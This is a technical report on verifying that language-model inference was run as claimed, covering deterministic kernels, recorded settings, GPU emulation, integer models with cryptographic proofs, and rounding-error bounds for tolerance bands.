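Servers vary more than the batch size. A server may split a long prompt into chunks, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began the same way. It also processes prompt tokens in parallel (prefill) but generates the answer one token at a time (decode). *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, in two configurations each, gave the same bits under all these variations. Three of the four configurations matched in every comparison on Llama3.1-8B, but all four had mismatches in every category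 on Gemma3-4B. Some of these mismatches arose because the length of the longest text in the batch determined whether an attention kernel applied Gemma's limited attention window, which changed how the kernel divided the sum.

The comparison of prefill with decode matters most for verification, because checking a finished answer in one pass takes much less compute than generating it again token by token. In the fourth Llama configuration, SGLang with kernels written in Triton, only 3 of 384 such comparisons matched. Qin and colleagues' own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and they support it with machine-checked proofs. So far it runs only on a single GPU and is slower than the standard modes.

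New kernels can also break batch invariance. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), which is about kernels written by AI agents, reports confirmed violations in released kernels. Xin and colleagues found that reading the source code doesn't show which kernels' outputs will match. On one model, 18 tuned configurations gave the same bits as the conservative default, while two settings of an attention kernel differed on 31 of 32 outputs. A verifier should therefore test a claim of batch invariance on the model and settings in use.

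Making only the tokens repeatable takes less compute. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that changing the batch size altered the chosen token at only 0.3 to 1.3% of steps, mostly where two candidates were nearly tied. Its system runs ordinary kernels and repeats a step with deterministic ones only when the top two scores are close. In tests, this gave identical answers while repeating 15 to 19% of steps on two models and about half on a third. The method suits a check that hashes the text, but a check that hashes activations would fail because their last bits still vary. The threshold for "close" also comes from testing, and a token that changed when the scores were further apart would go uncorrected.

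None of these kernels matches across GPU generations, because software can't alter the order in which a tensor core adds. Some libraries of reproducible operators solve a narrower problem. One called TBIK, which Xin and colleagues cite, fixes a single tree of additions so that the result doesn't depend on how many GPUs share the work. To match across generations, a library could avoid tensor cores and use the GPU's ordinary cores, where software controls the order. But tensor cores are at least ten times as fast as ordinary cores for some calculations, according to *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), so this would be an expensive way to serve a large model.

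### Pinning the hardware and software

The second way is to run the same software on the same kind of chip. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that does this and also uses fixed-order kernels. Each request specifies the GPU architecture, the driver version, the sampling rule, the random seed and the digest of a container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. The operator runs the request and signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output. Anyone can challenge the result within a fixed period, and a committee then repeats the run and compares the outputs byte for byte. If fewer than two thirds of the committee reproduce the operator's output, the operator loses a deposit.

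Alves and colleagues ran a set of 1,000 prompts on two machines with H100 GPUs, 10,000 runs in all, and every hash matched. No hashes matched between an A100 and an H100, although the text may often have been the same. The hash also covers the scores for the next token, which typically differed by only about 10⁻⁷.

EigenAI's results also matched when the number of GPUs changed, which seems to conflict with Cankaya, who lists the split among GPUs as something to hold constant. How the work is divided probably explains the difference. EigenAI builds on llama.cpp, which by default gives each GPU whole layers, and Cankaya also found that dividing a model this way leaves the bits unchanged. Splitting each layer across GPUs, called tensor parallelism, does change them, because the GPUs then have to add up their partial results.

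Alves and colleagues report that their deterministic kernels reach 95 to 98% of cuBLAS's throughput. Equipment is probably a larger burden than the lost speed, since every verifier needs the same GPU and has to keep the old software, and eventually the old chips, for as long as anyone might dispute a result. An agreement should name the GPU product rather than its generation, because products from the same generation can give different bits. In Cankaya's tests of seven products, two versions of the A100 gave the same bits, as did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200, but the A40 didn't match the A100, although Nvidia sells both as Ampere GPUs.

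An exact-match check can also reject an honest run because of a hardware fault. During testing, Alves and colleagues traced some mismatches to faulty memory, and they now require operators to turn on error correction. Without it, an honest operator could lose its deposit because of a flipped bit.

### Recording the settings

Cankaya's method doesn't change the prover's software. The tests used two common libraries, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, both unmodified and with no determinism settings turned on. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya compared activations and next-token probabilities between runs. When testing generation, Cankaya gave both runs the same tokens so that one changed token couldn't alter everything after it.

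The difference between runs was exactly zero when the GPU product, weights, software, division of work and batch size all stayed the same. The software includes PyTorch (the library that runs the model's operations), the attention library and the kernel that unpacks quantized weights. This held for models from several developers, including some with contexts of about 120,000 tokens. Runs differed only where a kernel used atomic additions, which add numbers in whatever order the processors finish. Qwen3 8B, quantized with GPTQ, was repeatable when vLLM used the Marlin kernel. With Marlin off, vLLM fell back to exllama, an older kernel that uses atomic additions, and repeated runs diverged. Kimi-K2-Thinking also varied between runs, and Cankaya traced this to the unpacking of its four-bit weights. Recording the settings can't fix this because the order in which processors finish isn't a setting,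 so the prover has to use a different kernel.

The other requests in a batch affected the result only through their number, not their content. The number made no difference when the model processed prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens in one pass. During generation, neighboring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical bits.

The prover has to record only one extra number per forward pass, the batch size. If the server mixes prompts and generation in the same batch, the prover also has to record the type and length of each entry. This is very little data, but it reveals how busy the server was.

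### Simulating the GPU

With a full record, a verifier who owns the same GPU can repeat the run. Cankaya also wrote a program that predicts the GPU's output on an ordinary CPU. It has to reproduce rounding at several levels:

1. **Inside the tensor core.** On an A100, the core takes the running total and eight products and lines them up with the largest. It then cuts off any digits that fall outside a fixed window, adds what remains as integers and truncates the result.
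2. **Special functions.** GPUs approximate exponentials, reciprocals and square roots, and the results can be up to two units off in the last binary digit. Cankaya ran these instructions on the hardware and stored the results. The table for the exponential covers every possible 32-bit input and takes up 4 GB.
3. **Kernels.** The program adds blocks of products in the same order as the GPU kernel. It also rounds to BF16 wherever the GPU writes a result to memory, and rounds only once where the compiler has fused two operations.
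4. **Kernel choice.** cuBLAS is proprietary, and Cankaya found no obvious pattern in how it chooses kernels. The program therefore looks up each matrix shape in a catalog that has to be built once for each GPU product.

Cankaya tested the predictions on Qwen3-4B, using both cuBLAS and CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source kernel library:

| Part of the model | GPU | Differences from the real output |
|---|---|---|
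| Feed-forward block, CUTLASS | A100, L40, L40S, H100 | None |
| Feed-forward block, cuBLAS | A100, L40S | None |
| Feed-forward block, cuBLAS | H100 | None at 250 tokens or more; at 100 tokens, 37.9% of the numbers in one matrix product |
| Attention block | A100 | None in 71 million numbers |
| Whole model | A100 | None |

The H100 failure came from a family of proprietary kernels called nvjet, which cuBLAS sometimes uses for short texts. The whole-model result covers only one small model on one type of GPU. The comparisons are also for texts processed in a single pass, so they don't show a match for token-by-token generation. Most leading models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. Cankaya read the code for one such model and found no new kinds of arithmetic, but hasn't emulated one. Training and AMD's chips are also untested.

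Badash and colleagues work out a tensor core's behavior by feeding it chosen numbers. For example, to find which products the chip adds together, they fill one group of products with large numbers that cancel out. If the total is the same as when the group contains only zeros, the chip adds that group separately. Otherwise, the chip loses smaller numbers before the large ones cancel. The team found that the A100 adds the running total and eight products, then adds the other eight, whereas the H100 adds all sixteen at once and keeps one more bit. Their CPU simulators matched the hardware on all 100,000 random 16 × 16 multiplications and on much larger matrices.

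Badash and colleagues write that the verifier needs to know only which GPU the prover used. This is true of a single tensor-core operation, and their tests called the hardware through their own kernels. To reproduce a whole model, the verifier also has to know which kernel the library chose. The paper leaves attention and complete models to future work. Cankaya's emulator gets much further toward reproducing a whole model, but it relies on other researchers' descriptions of the tensor core. It is reassuring that both projects model the A100 as adding eight products at a time and truncating.

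Simulation is slow, but the verifier needs to do it only for a sample. In the earlier example of 3,200 random checks, with records of 6,000 tokens each, the arithmetic alone would keep about three large server CPUs busy for a day if the model uses 100 billion parameters per token. Cankaya expects emulation to multiply that by at least ten, to thirty or more CPUs. That is affordable for a government inspector, though probably not for an ordinary customer.

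### Comparing different GPUs without simulation

A verifier with the wrong GPU could simply re-run the model and see whether the results are close. Cankaya measured what such a comparison can detect, using a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖*y*(claimed) − *y*(replayed)‖ / Δ(hardware).

The numerator is the distance between the two outputs when both the GPU and one setting differ. The denominator is the average distance when only the GPU differs. The wrong setting stands out from the hardware noise when the ratio is well above 1, but not when it is near 1.

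| Setting that differed | SNR, prefill | SNR, decode |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization format (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention implementation | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size (nine sizes from 1 to 17) | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Marlin kernel on or off | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Tensor parallelism (1, 2 or 4 GPUs) | 0.90 | – |
| Batch size in decode, replayed as prefill on the same type of GPU | – | 0.98 |

A verifier using another type of GPU can therefore detect a different quantization format, but not a different batch size or degree of tensor parallelism. This matters to an inspector looking for unreported work, because a tolerance band wide enough for legitimate hardware differences would also accept a false batch size. The Marlin result is also a problem, because turning Marlin off with GPTQ weights makes exact repetition impossible, and a comparison across GPUs wouldn't reveal that the prover had done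 so.

The last row involves only A100s. Replaying generated text in a single pass takes little compute, but it introduces enough rounding differences of its own to hide the batch size. The verifier has to repeat the generation step by step to check the batch size.

### What to record

Cankaya's conditions cover the arithmetic. A complete record also needs the inputs, the sampling and the other things a server can vary:

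| Item | What the prover should record |
|---|---|
| Weights | Digest of the file actually used, including its quantization format |
| Input | The tokens the model received, after the template was applied |
| GPU | Exact product, and whether memory error correction was on |
| Division of work | Degree of tensor parallelism, separately for prefill and decode |
| Software | Container digest, with driver, CUDA, PyTorch, serving program and attention library versions |
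| Kernels | Any custom kernels, the quantization kernel, and any fixed or autotuned selection values |
| Each forward pass | Batch size, with the type and length of each entry in mixed batches |
| Prompt handling | Chunk sizes, and how much of the prompt came from stored results |
| Sampling | Rule, temperature, random seed and generator |

Most of these entries stay the same for weeks, so the prover can sign them once and refer to them by digest. Only the input, seed, batch and prompt-handling entries change from request to request. With batch-invariant kernels, the prover can leave out the batch size, and also the prompt handling if tests have shown that it doesn't affect the bits.

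### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When a re-run doesn't match, a verifier can narrow down the reason in this order:

1. Run the same request twice on the verifier's own machine, with every setting fixed. If the two runs differ, the fault is on the verifier's side. Likely causes are atomic additions, autotuning or bad memory.
2. Compare the weight digests and the input tokens. A template that inserts the date can change the prompt overnight.
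3. Feed the prover's tokens into the re-run and compare the activations layer by layer. The first array that differs shows where to look. If it comes from attention, for example, the cause may be the attention library, the chunk size or reused results. The prover has to have kept hashes of the intermediate arrays, or be willing to repeat the run.
4. Use the size of the difference as a guide. Cankaya found that number formats and quantization had the largest effects, followed by the attention implementation and then the GPU product. Batch size, tensor parallelism and the choice between prefill and decode had smaller ones.
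5. Change one setting at a time and keep the changes that bring the results closer. The effects are roughly additive, so correcting one error should shrink the distance even if others remain.
6. If the hash matches, compare the setting that worked with the one the prover reported.

The last step is easy to skip. Trying many settings doesn't make a match less reliable, but a verifier who accepts any setting that works has let the prover choose it. The verifier has also learned that the record was wrong.

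If no re-run matches, the verifier is left with the same doubt as with the quantized file that nobody could rebuild, so the parties need to agree beforehand how to treat a mismatch. EigenAI counts it against the operator, which is fair only because the operator agreed to an exact environment in advance.

### Whether exact matching makes bands unnecessary

Cankaya argues that a full record removes plausible deniability and makes verification a simple pass or fail. The evidence supports this when the prover and verifier share a complete record and the means to reproduce it.

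An exact match is harder when a provider spreads its requests over several kinds of GPU. Each record then has to name the kind used, and the verifier needs a GPU of each kind or an emulator for it. This looks achievable for recent Nvidia chips. Cankaya expects the method to extend to AMD chips, whose matrix circuits other researchers have already profiled, but nobody has shown it for a whole model. Until someone does, a verifier without matching hardware has to use a tolerance band instead.

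Undisclosed kernels hinder emulation more than repetition. A verifier with the right GPU can run a compiled kernel without knowing how it works, as Cankaya's tests did with cuBLAS. The provider would have to hand over the compiled file, perhaps to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. If the provider refuses, the verifier can't do an exact check. Customers of an ordinary API can't do one either if the provider doesn't disclose the GPU, the software or the batch size.

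Exact matching is supposed to catch false reports, but it catches a false setting only if the true setting gives different bits. A prover who claimed an A100 but used an H100 would fail the check, as would one who hid a different quantization format. Cankaya's results show several ways a false report could pass. The H100 and H200 give identical bits, even though an arms-control agreement might treat them differently. When prompts above about 4,000 tokens are processed in one pass, a prover could add unreported requests to the batch without changing the result. During generation, a prover might pass after reporting a batch of 4 when there were 5.

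An exact match shows that the reported settings would have produced this output, but not that the prover used them or that they were acceptable. A provider could truthfully report a quantized model and pass, even if the customer had paid for full precision. Qin and colleagues give the extreme case of an engine that returns zeros for every request, which is deterministic. The verifier still has to compare the record with what the prover promised.

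The choice of kernel therefore depends on what the verifier wants to know. A customer checking that an answer came from the right model should prefer batch-invariant kernels, because they remove the need to record the traffic. An inspector looking for hidden work should avoid them, because they give the same bits at every batch size. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on the property the inspector cares about. The standard kernels in these tests would only partly meet that requirement for batch size, since they give the same bits for long prompts at every batch size.

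## Using integer arithmetic and cryptographic proofs

An exact match on floating-point hardware requires a record of every setting that affects rounding. A model that uses integer arithmetic needs a much shorter record, because the order of addition doesn't change the result. Integer arithmetic also lets a prover give each answer a cryptographic proof that a customer can check without the weights or a GPU. But the integer model can give different answers from the floating-point model it replaces.

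### Why integer sums don't depend on their order

In the toy format described earlier, 7 + 4 − 5 came to 5 or 6, depending on the order, because the hardware rounded after each addition. Integer addition involves no rounding, so the answer is 6 in either order, as long as every number fits in the space the hardware allows for it.

If a register holds only −128 to 127 and clips anything outside that range, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Working from the left, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27, because 100 + 100 is clipped to 127. Working from the right, it gives 100. Ordinary processor instructions wrap around instead, so 127 + 1 becomes −128. With wrapping, the order doesn't matter, but a total that doesn't fit is still wrong, so the designer has to make the register wide enough for the longest sum. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer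 Arithmetic*, describes an engine called tritify in which no weight's integer code exceeds 265,720. A 64-bit register can hold the sum of over a hundred million products of numbers that size, far more than a language model ever adds up at once.

Model weights are fractions, so a developer first has to convert them. Each number becomes an integer code, and a group of numbers shares a scale, so that the value is roughly code × scale. Take the weights 0.30, −0.12 and 0.25 with a scale of 0.01, and the inputs 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0 with a scale of 0.1:

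1. The codes are 30, −12 and 25 for the weights, and 20, 15 and −10 for the inputs.
2. The products are 600, −180 and −250, which add up to 170 in any order.
3. The two scales multiply to 0.001, so 170 stands for 0.17.
4. If the next layer uses a scale of 0.02, the code becomes 170 × 0.001 ÷ 0.02 = 8.5, which needs rounding. Rounding halves away from zero gives 9, but rounding them to the nearest even number gives 8.

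An integer model still rounds, but at set steps and by a written rule. Karim's engine rounds halves away from zero. It stores every scale as an integer divided by a power of two, so rescaling takes one multiplication and a shift. It looks up functions such as exponentials in precomputed tables and calculates square roots with integer arithmetic. Two machines that follow the whole specification produce the same bytes, so a verifier can compare hashes.

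In Karim's tests, Qwen2.5-0.5B's output scores had the same hash on an Apple M3 Max and an AMD server processor. GLM-4.5-Air, which has 107 billion parameters, was split across three machines, none of which had enough memory to hold it, and the hashes matched those of a single-machine run at all 46 layers. On GPUs, Karim has shown bit-identical results only for one matrix multiplication, on Apple's chip. Barry's DetLLM, a similar project that Karim cites, produced the same hash for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on two generations of Nvidia GPU and on CPUs from three makers.

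Batching can still affect the result. Karim's engine sets the scale of each array of activations from its largest entry, so a different batch can change the scale and therefore the codes. The prover therefore has to record how the server grouped the work. DetLLM avoids this problem by choosing scales that don't depend on the rest of the batch.

Karim claims no speed advantage over floating-point inference. At its fastest, the engine took 11.4 seconds to run the half-billion-parameter model once over 512 tokens. The three machines took over ten minutes to produce a seven-token answer from GLM-4.5-Air. The verifier also has to repeat the computation or a sample of it. Karim leaves a protocol against dishonest servers to future work.

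### What a proof of inference shows

A cryptographic proof spares the verifier the re-run. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the idea as committing to a model and then proving that each response came from it. The steps are:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them.
2. For each request, the provider runs the model and builds a proof of one precise statement: the committed weights, applied to this prompt under the published rules of arithmetic, give this answer.
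3. The customer checks the proof using the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the weights. A short proof with this property is called a zkSNARK.

Freivalds' algorithm checks a matrix product without recomputing it. To test whether *Y* = *WX*, the verifier picks a random vector *r* and compares *Yr* with *W*(*Xr*). This requires only matrix-vector products, which take far less work than multiplying two matrices. If the arithmetic uses integers modulo a large prime *p*, a wrong *Y* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. With floating-point numbers, the two sides would usually differ slightly even for an honestly computed *Y*, so the verifier would need a tolerance. Proof systems use more elaborate random tests that also let the verifier do without *W*. They prove statements about integer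 models because these tests, too, rely on exact equations.

A valid proof doesn't show the customer whether the committed weights belong to the advertised model. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, points out that the commitment has to come from a trusted party, just as a weight file's digest does. A valid proof also doesn't show how much computation the provider did. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, cite an attack called Hollow-LLM, which uses secret weights that satisfy the model's equations but require almost no computation.

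### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype that it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The team tested it on a four-bit integer version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these measurements:

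| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 with 24 CPU cores |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request |
| Verification time | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time, relative to vLLM | About 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

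At that speed, proving a full-length request takes about nine seconds, less time than the customer's CPU needs to check the proof. The comparison with vLLM covers only reading the prompt. Generating text takes more GPU time per token, so the overhead relative to a complete answer should be lower. A provider could also prove only the requests that a customer picks afterwards. Proving one in a hundred would take slightly less GPU time than vLLM uses to read all hundred prompts.

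FlashProve is much faster than earlier systems. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), citing Anthropic's technical report, reports that the VerInf system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. But FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights.

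The team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to prove three properties of the protocol. Completeness means that honest proofs pass, soundness means that a prover can't feasibly get a false statement accepted, and zero-knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the statement's truth. Lean also guarantees that a slow verifier written in Lean accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers.

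The fast C++ verifier, meant for everyday use, has no such guarantee, although the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. The prover hasn't been formally verified either. A bug there could leak the weights or make honest proofs fail, but it shouldn't get a false claim past a sound verifier. As Help Net Security reports, Anthropic also doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code.

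A proof covers only the token positions that the parties choose to check. The main benchmark checked one generated token per request, which wouldn't protect the rest of a reply. However, Ticong reports that checking every token made no measurable difference to speed.

### Proving a random sample

Sampled Layerwise Proofs, a system Lim and Yong published in September 2026, reduces the work by proving only part of the computation. The prover runs an integer version of the model, divides the run into chunks and commits to the activations at every boundary. A random draw then selects some chunks, and the prover proves those chunks and the first and last ones, which tie the run to the prompt and the answer.

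For Llama-2-70B, the prover committed to 163 chunks and proved five, three of them chosen at random. If exactly one of the 161 chunks open to random selection is false, the chance of checking it is 3/161, or 1.9%. Reaching 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. On the much smaller TinyLlama, proving seven of 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove them all and gave an 11% chance of checking a single false chunk. Sampling here therefore reduced the chance of detection more than it reduced proving time, although a cheat that corrupts many chunks is easier to catch.

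The draw also has to be unpredictable. If it depends only on the prover's own commitments, a dishonest prover can make new ones until the draw misses the false chunk. With the 70B settings this would take 1.02 attempts on average, so the check would provide almost no protection. The random value has to come from an outside source, after the prover has fixed a single set of commitments.

Committing and proving took 21 minutes for the 70B model, and the verifier checked the proof in 46 seconds without the weights. But the integer run, with a context of only eight tokens, took 13.5 hours on a CPU server with 2 TB of memory. Lim and Yong also packed twelve TinyLlama requests into one proof, which cut the proving time per request to about a sixth. The twelve requests share one random draw, so packing them doesn't give the verifier twelve chances to catch cheating.

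This system is also not fully exact, because its equations for normalization accept any result within a stated error. Lim and Yong haven't shown that every accepted result leads to the same tokens, and they cite work by Zamir in which small deviations at each layer steer a network's final output. Proving every chunk might therefore still leave room to change the output. The integer model also wasn't fully repeatable on a GPU. In 4 of 20 repeated runs it gave different tokens, which Lim and Yong attribute to floating-point operations on the device.

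### How closely an integer model follows the original

The three projects measured agreement with floating-point inference in different ways and tested speed on different models and machines, so their figures can't be used to rank them.

| | FlashProve | Sampled Layerwise Proofs | tritify |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier does | Checks a proof | Checks a proof of a sample | Repeats the run |
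| What a pass covers | The chosen token positions | The sampled chunks and both ends | The whole run, for a fixed batching schedule |
| Largest model | 400 billion parameters | 70 billion | 107 billion |
| Measured speed | 110 tokens per second to prove | 13.5 hours to run, 21 minutes to prove | Over 10 minutes for seven tokens |
| Agreement with floating point | 0 of 192 whole replies | 85% of tokens (TinyLlama) | 509 of 512 tokens (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |

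Anthropic's team used the integer model to score 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference, without generating full proofs. Ticong reports that none matched the integer model's top token at every position. A strict check would therefore have rejected all 192 honest replies. Rounding may not be the only reason, since Infobae notes that random sampling can also produce text the proof doesn't cover.

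Two sets of replies can agree on most tokens and still have almost no whole replies in common. If each token matched independently with a probability of 509/512, a 100-token reply would match in full 56% of the time and a 500-token reply 5% of the time. At 85% per token, even a 20-token reply would match only 4% of the time. These figures are rough because tokens in a real reply aren't independent.

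Errors in converting a model to integers can do much more damage than rounding, and neither a proof nor a hash reveals them. An early integer version of TinyLlama kept only 12 bits for the running total that passes from layer to layer, and it wrote nonsense. It agreed with the original on 16% of tokens, compared with about 90% after Lim and Yong widened the total to about 24 bits. A proof of the broken version's computation would have been just as valid. Karim ran OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, on six machines and got the same hash as on one machine, but that build used a normalization constant ten times too small. It chose the same experts as the original in only 45.5% of decisions. Correcting the constant raised that to 508 of 512 (99.2%).

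### Accepting tokens that aren't the top choice

FlashProve has a second scoring rule for replies that the strict one would reject. It allows tokens other than the integer model's top choice, within limits that the parties configure. A simple rule of this kind would accept token *t* if

*s*(top) − *s*(*t*) ≤ τ,

where *s* is the integer model's score. With τ at 0.2, a token scoring 8.1 passes when the top token scores 8.2, but one scoring 7.5 fails. The proof can still be exact about the scores. The tolerance is in the decision about which scores to accept, so τ involves the same trade-off between false rejections and false acceptances as any other threshold.

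Passing this check doesn't show how the provider produced the text. A cheaper model would pass if its tokens stayed within the limits, and so would a person who chose among the permitted tokens by hand. If 20 positions in a reply each allow two tokens, about a million replies are acceptable, and a dishonest provider can send whichever it prefers. A cryptographic proof doesn't reduce that number, because each of those replies satisfies the statement being proved.

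### Which model to serve

A provider that wants the strict proof has to serve the integer model with a fixed rule for choosing tokens. Customers then know exactly which model produced a reply, but earlier tests of the floating-point model don't automatically apply to the integer version. An evaluator would have to test that version and publish that version's commitment with the results. A provider that keeps serving the floating-point model can prove only that its replies are plausible under the integer model.

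If an auditor can hold the weights and has the right hardware, repeating the floating-point run avoids this choice and uses much less GPU time than a proof. Proofs make more sense when the weights must stay secret and the customer needs certainty about a few short answers, such as those in a safety evaluation.

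## Setting a band from rounding-error bounds

A verifier who re-runs a floating-point model on different hardware has to decide how large a difference to allow. One way is to calculate how much rounding error the arithmetic could produce. This requires only the number format and the input values, not trusted runs or a particular GPU. Most of a model's arithmetic consists of long sums, so the analysis starts with a single sum.

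### The worst case for one sum

A correctly rounded addition gives

fl(*x* + *y*) = (*x* + *y*)(1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ *u*.

Here fl(*x* + *y*) is the computed result, and *u* is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error of one rounded operation. In FP32, *u* is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

Suppose the hardware adds four numbers from left to right. The first two go through three roundings, the third through two and the last through one. With *n* numbers, the first goes through *n* − 1 roundings, each of which multiplies it by a factor of the form 1 + δ. A product of *k* such factors differs from 1 by at most

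γₖ = *ku* / (1 − *ku*),

as long as *ku* is less than 1. No number goes through more than *n* − 1 additions, so the computed total *ŝ* and the exact total *s* satisfy

|*ŝ* − *s*| ≤ γₙ₋₁ (|*x*₁| + … + |*x*ₙ|).

This bound holds for every order of addition, so a verifier can use it without knowing the prover's reduction order. A verifier who does know the order can use a much narrower band. If a GPU adds 4,096 numbers in pairs, then adds the pair totals in pairs, and so on, each number goes through only 12 additions, so the multiplier is γ₁₂, which is about 340 times smaller than γ₄₀₉₅.

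When a machine sums 4,096 FP32 numbers whose absolute values average 1, *k* is 4,095 and γₖ is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. The absolute values add up to 4,096, so the computed total could be off by as much as 1.0. That error is small if all the numbers are positive and the total is 4,096, but with mixed signs the total may be only about 60, and the same error is nearly 2% of it. Two honest machines could also err in opposite directions, so their results could differ by twice the bound.

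### Allowing for errors that cancel

The error reaches the worst case only if every rounding error is as large as possible and they all push the total the same way. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, instead treat the rounding errors as independent random numbers with a mean of zero. The errors then partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of additions, like the distance covered by a random walk. Their replacement for γₖ is

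γ̃ₖ(λ) = exp(λ√*k* *u* + *ku*²/(1 − *u*)) − 1 ≈ λ√*k* *u*,

where a larger λ makes the bound more cautious. The bound on a sum then holds with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²(1 − *u*)²/2), which is 99.93% at λ = 4. For the 4,096 numbers, the multiplier falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and the largest permitted error to about 0.06. The advantage grows with the length of the sum. At λ = 4 the two bounds are equal for 16 additions, and for fewer than that the worst-case bound is tighter.

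The 99.93% applies to one sum, and a single matrix multiplication can contain millions. The guarantee alone would allow about 670 in every million honest results to fall outside the band. In practice the errors are much smaller. Higham and Mary computed 5,000 inner products (sums of products) of random numbers between 0 and 1 in single precision. Even with λ set to 1, where the theorem gives no guarantee, only one result exceeded the bound, by about 2%. In *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*, they prove still smaller bounds for data whose mean is at or near zero.

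Rounding errors aren't really random, though, and treating them as random fails in some predictable cases. In a very long sum of positive numbers, the total eventually becomes so large that adding another small number doesn't change it, and every addition then loses a little in the same direction. In Higham and Mary's single-precision test this began at around a million terms, and in half precision it begins at around ten thousand. When all the numbers are equal, the same rounding error repeats many times. In both cases the error grows faster than √*k*, so raising λ doesn't make the bound hold. Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, derive a √*n* bound that doesn't assume independent errors, but they acknowledge the objection that rounding errors don't behave like random variables.

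Hardware can break the assumptions too. The tensor cores described earlier cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest number, so a positive total always errs downwards, by up to nearly 2*u* at each step instead of *u*. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) extends the method to such biased errors, and in its GPU tests its bounds matched the observed error growth more closely. A verifier who ignores the bias could reject an honest result if the sum is long enough.

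### Where the worst-case bound stops being useful

As *ku* approaches 1, the denominator of γₖ approaches zero and the band grows without limit. The bound is already useless when *ku* is one half, because γₖ is then 1 and the permitted error equals the sum of the absolute values. The true total can't be larger in magnitude than that sum, so a prover who returned zero every time would pass.

| Format | Unit roundoff | Additions at which zero always passes | Additions at which the bound no longer exists |
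|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 2⁻²⁴ | 8.4 million | 16.8 million |
| FP16 | 2⁻¹¹ | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| BF16 | 2⁻⁸ | 128 | 256 |
| FP8 (four significant digits) | 2⁻⁴ | 8 | 16 |

Higham and Mary found that with a thousand or more numbers in FP16, the worst-case bound couldn't guarantee a single correct digit, although the actual error was only around 1%. The probabilistic bound stays useful for larger counts, but eventually it also becomes too loose to help. For 4,096 numbers at λ = 4, its multiplier is 0.13 in FP16 and 1.9 in BF16.

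Language models mostly avoid such sums. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual practice in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, which is to multiply low-precision numbers but add the products in a longer format. The additions then have FP32's small *u*, and the hardware rounds to BF16 only when it stores the result. That one rounding can still add more error than all the additions. BF16 numbers between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart, so rounding a total of about 60 can add an error of up to 0.125, twice the probabilistic bound for the 4,095 additions in FP32.

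### Following an error through softmax

An operator is a single step in the software's representation of the network, such as a matrix multiplication. Many operators consist of several smaller steps, and an error in one carries into the next. The error after each smaller step is the incoming error multiplied by the step's derivative, which measures how strongly the output responds to the input, plus the rounding error of the step itself.

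Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, shows how this works. Take the scores 10, 9 and 8, and follow the highest one through the formulas in *TAO*, the scheme mentioned earlier that checks a network operation by operation:

1. Subtract the largest score *m* from each score: *z* = *x* − *m*. The error is at most *u*(|*x*| + |*m*|). For the top score, *z* is 0 and the bound is 20*u*.
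2. Take the exponential: *e* = exp(*z*). The derivative of the exponential is *e* itself, so the error is at most *e* times the error in *z*, plus 2*u* × *e* for the GPU's approximation. Here *e* is 1 and the bound is 22*u*.
3. Add the exponentials: *S* = 1 + 0.368 + 0.135 = 1.503. The errors in the three exponentials come to about 32*u*, and the two additions contribute γ₂*S*, about 3*u*. The bound is 35*u*.
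4. Divide: *y* = *e*/*S* = 0.665. The error in *e* contributes about 15*u*, the error in *S* about 16*u*, and the final rounding less than 1*u*. The bound is 31*u*.

In FP32, 31*u* is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Most of it comes from the 20*u* allowed for the first step, which is unnecessary. Floating-point hardware subtracts two positive numbers exactly if neither is more than twice the other, so all three subtractions are error-free. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) makes the allowance proportional to *x* − *m* instead of to the two scores, which reduces the final bound to about 5*u*. The narrower band still accepts every honest run, so part of the original width came only from how the formula was written.

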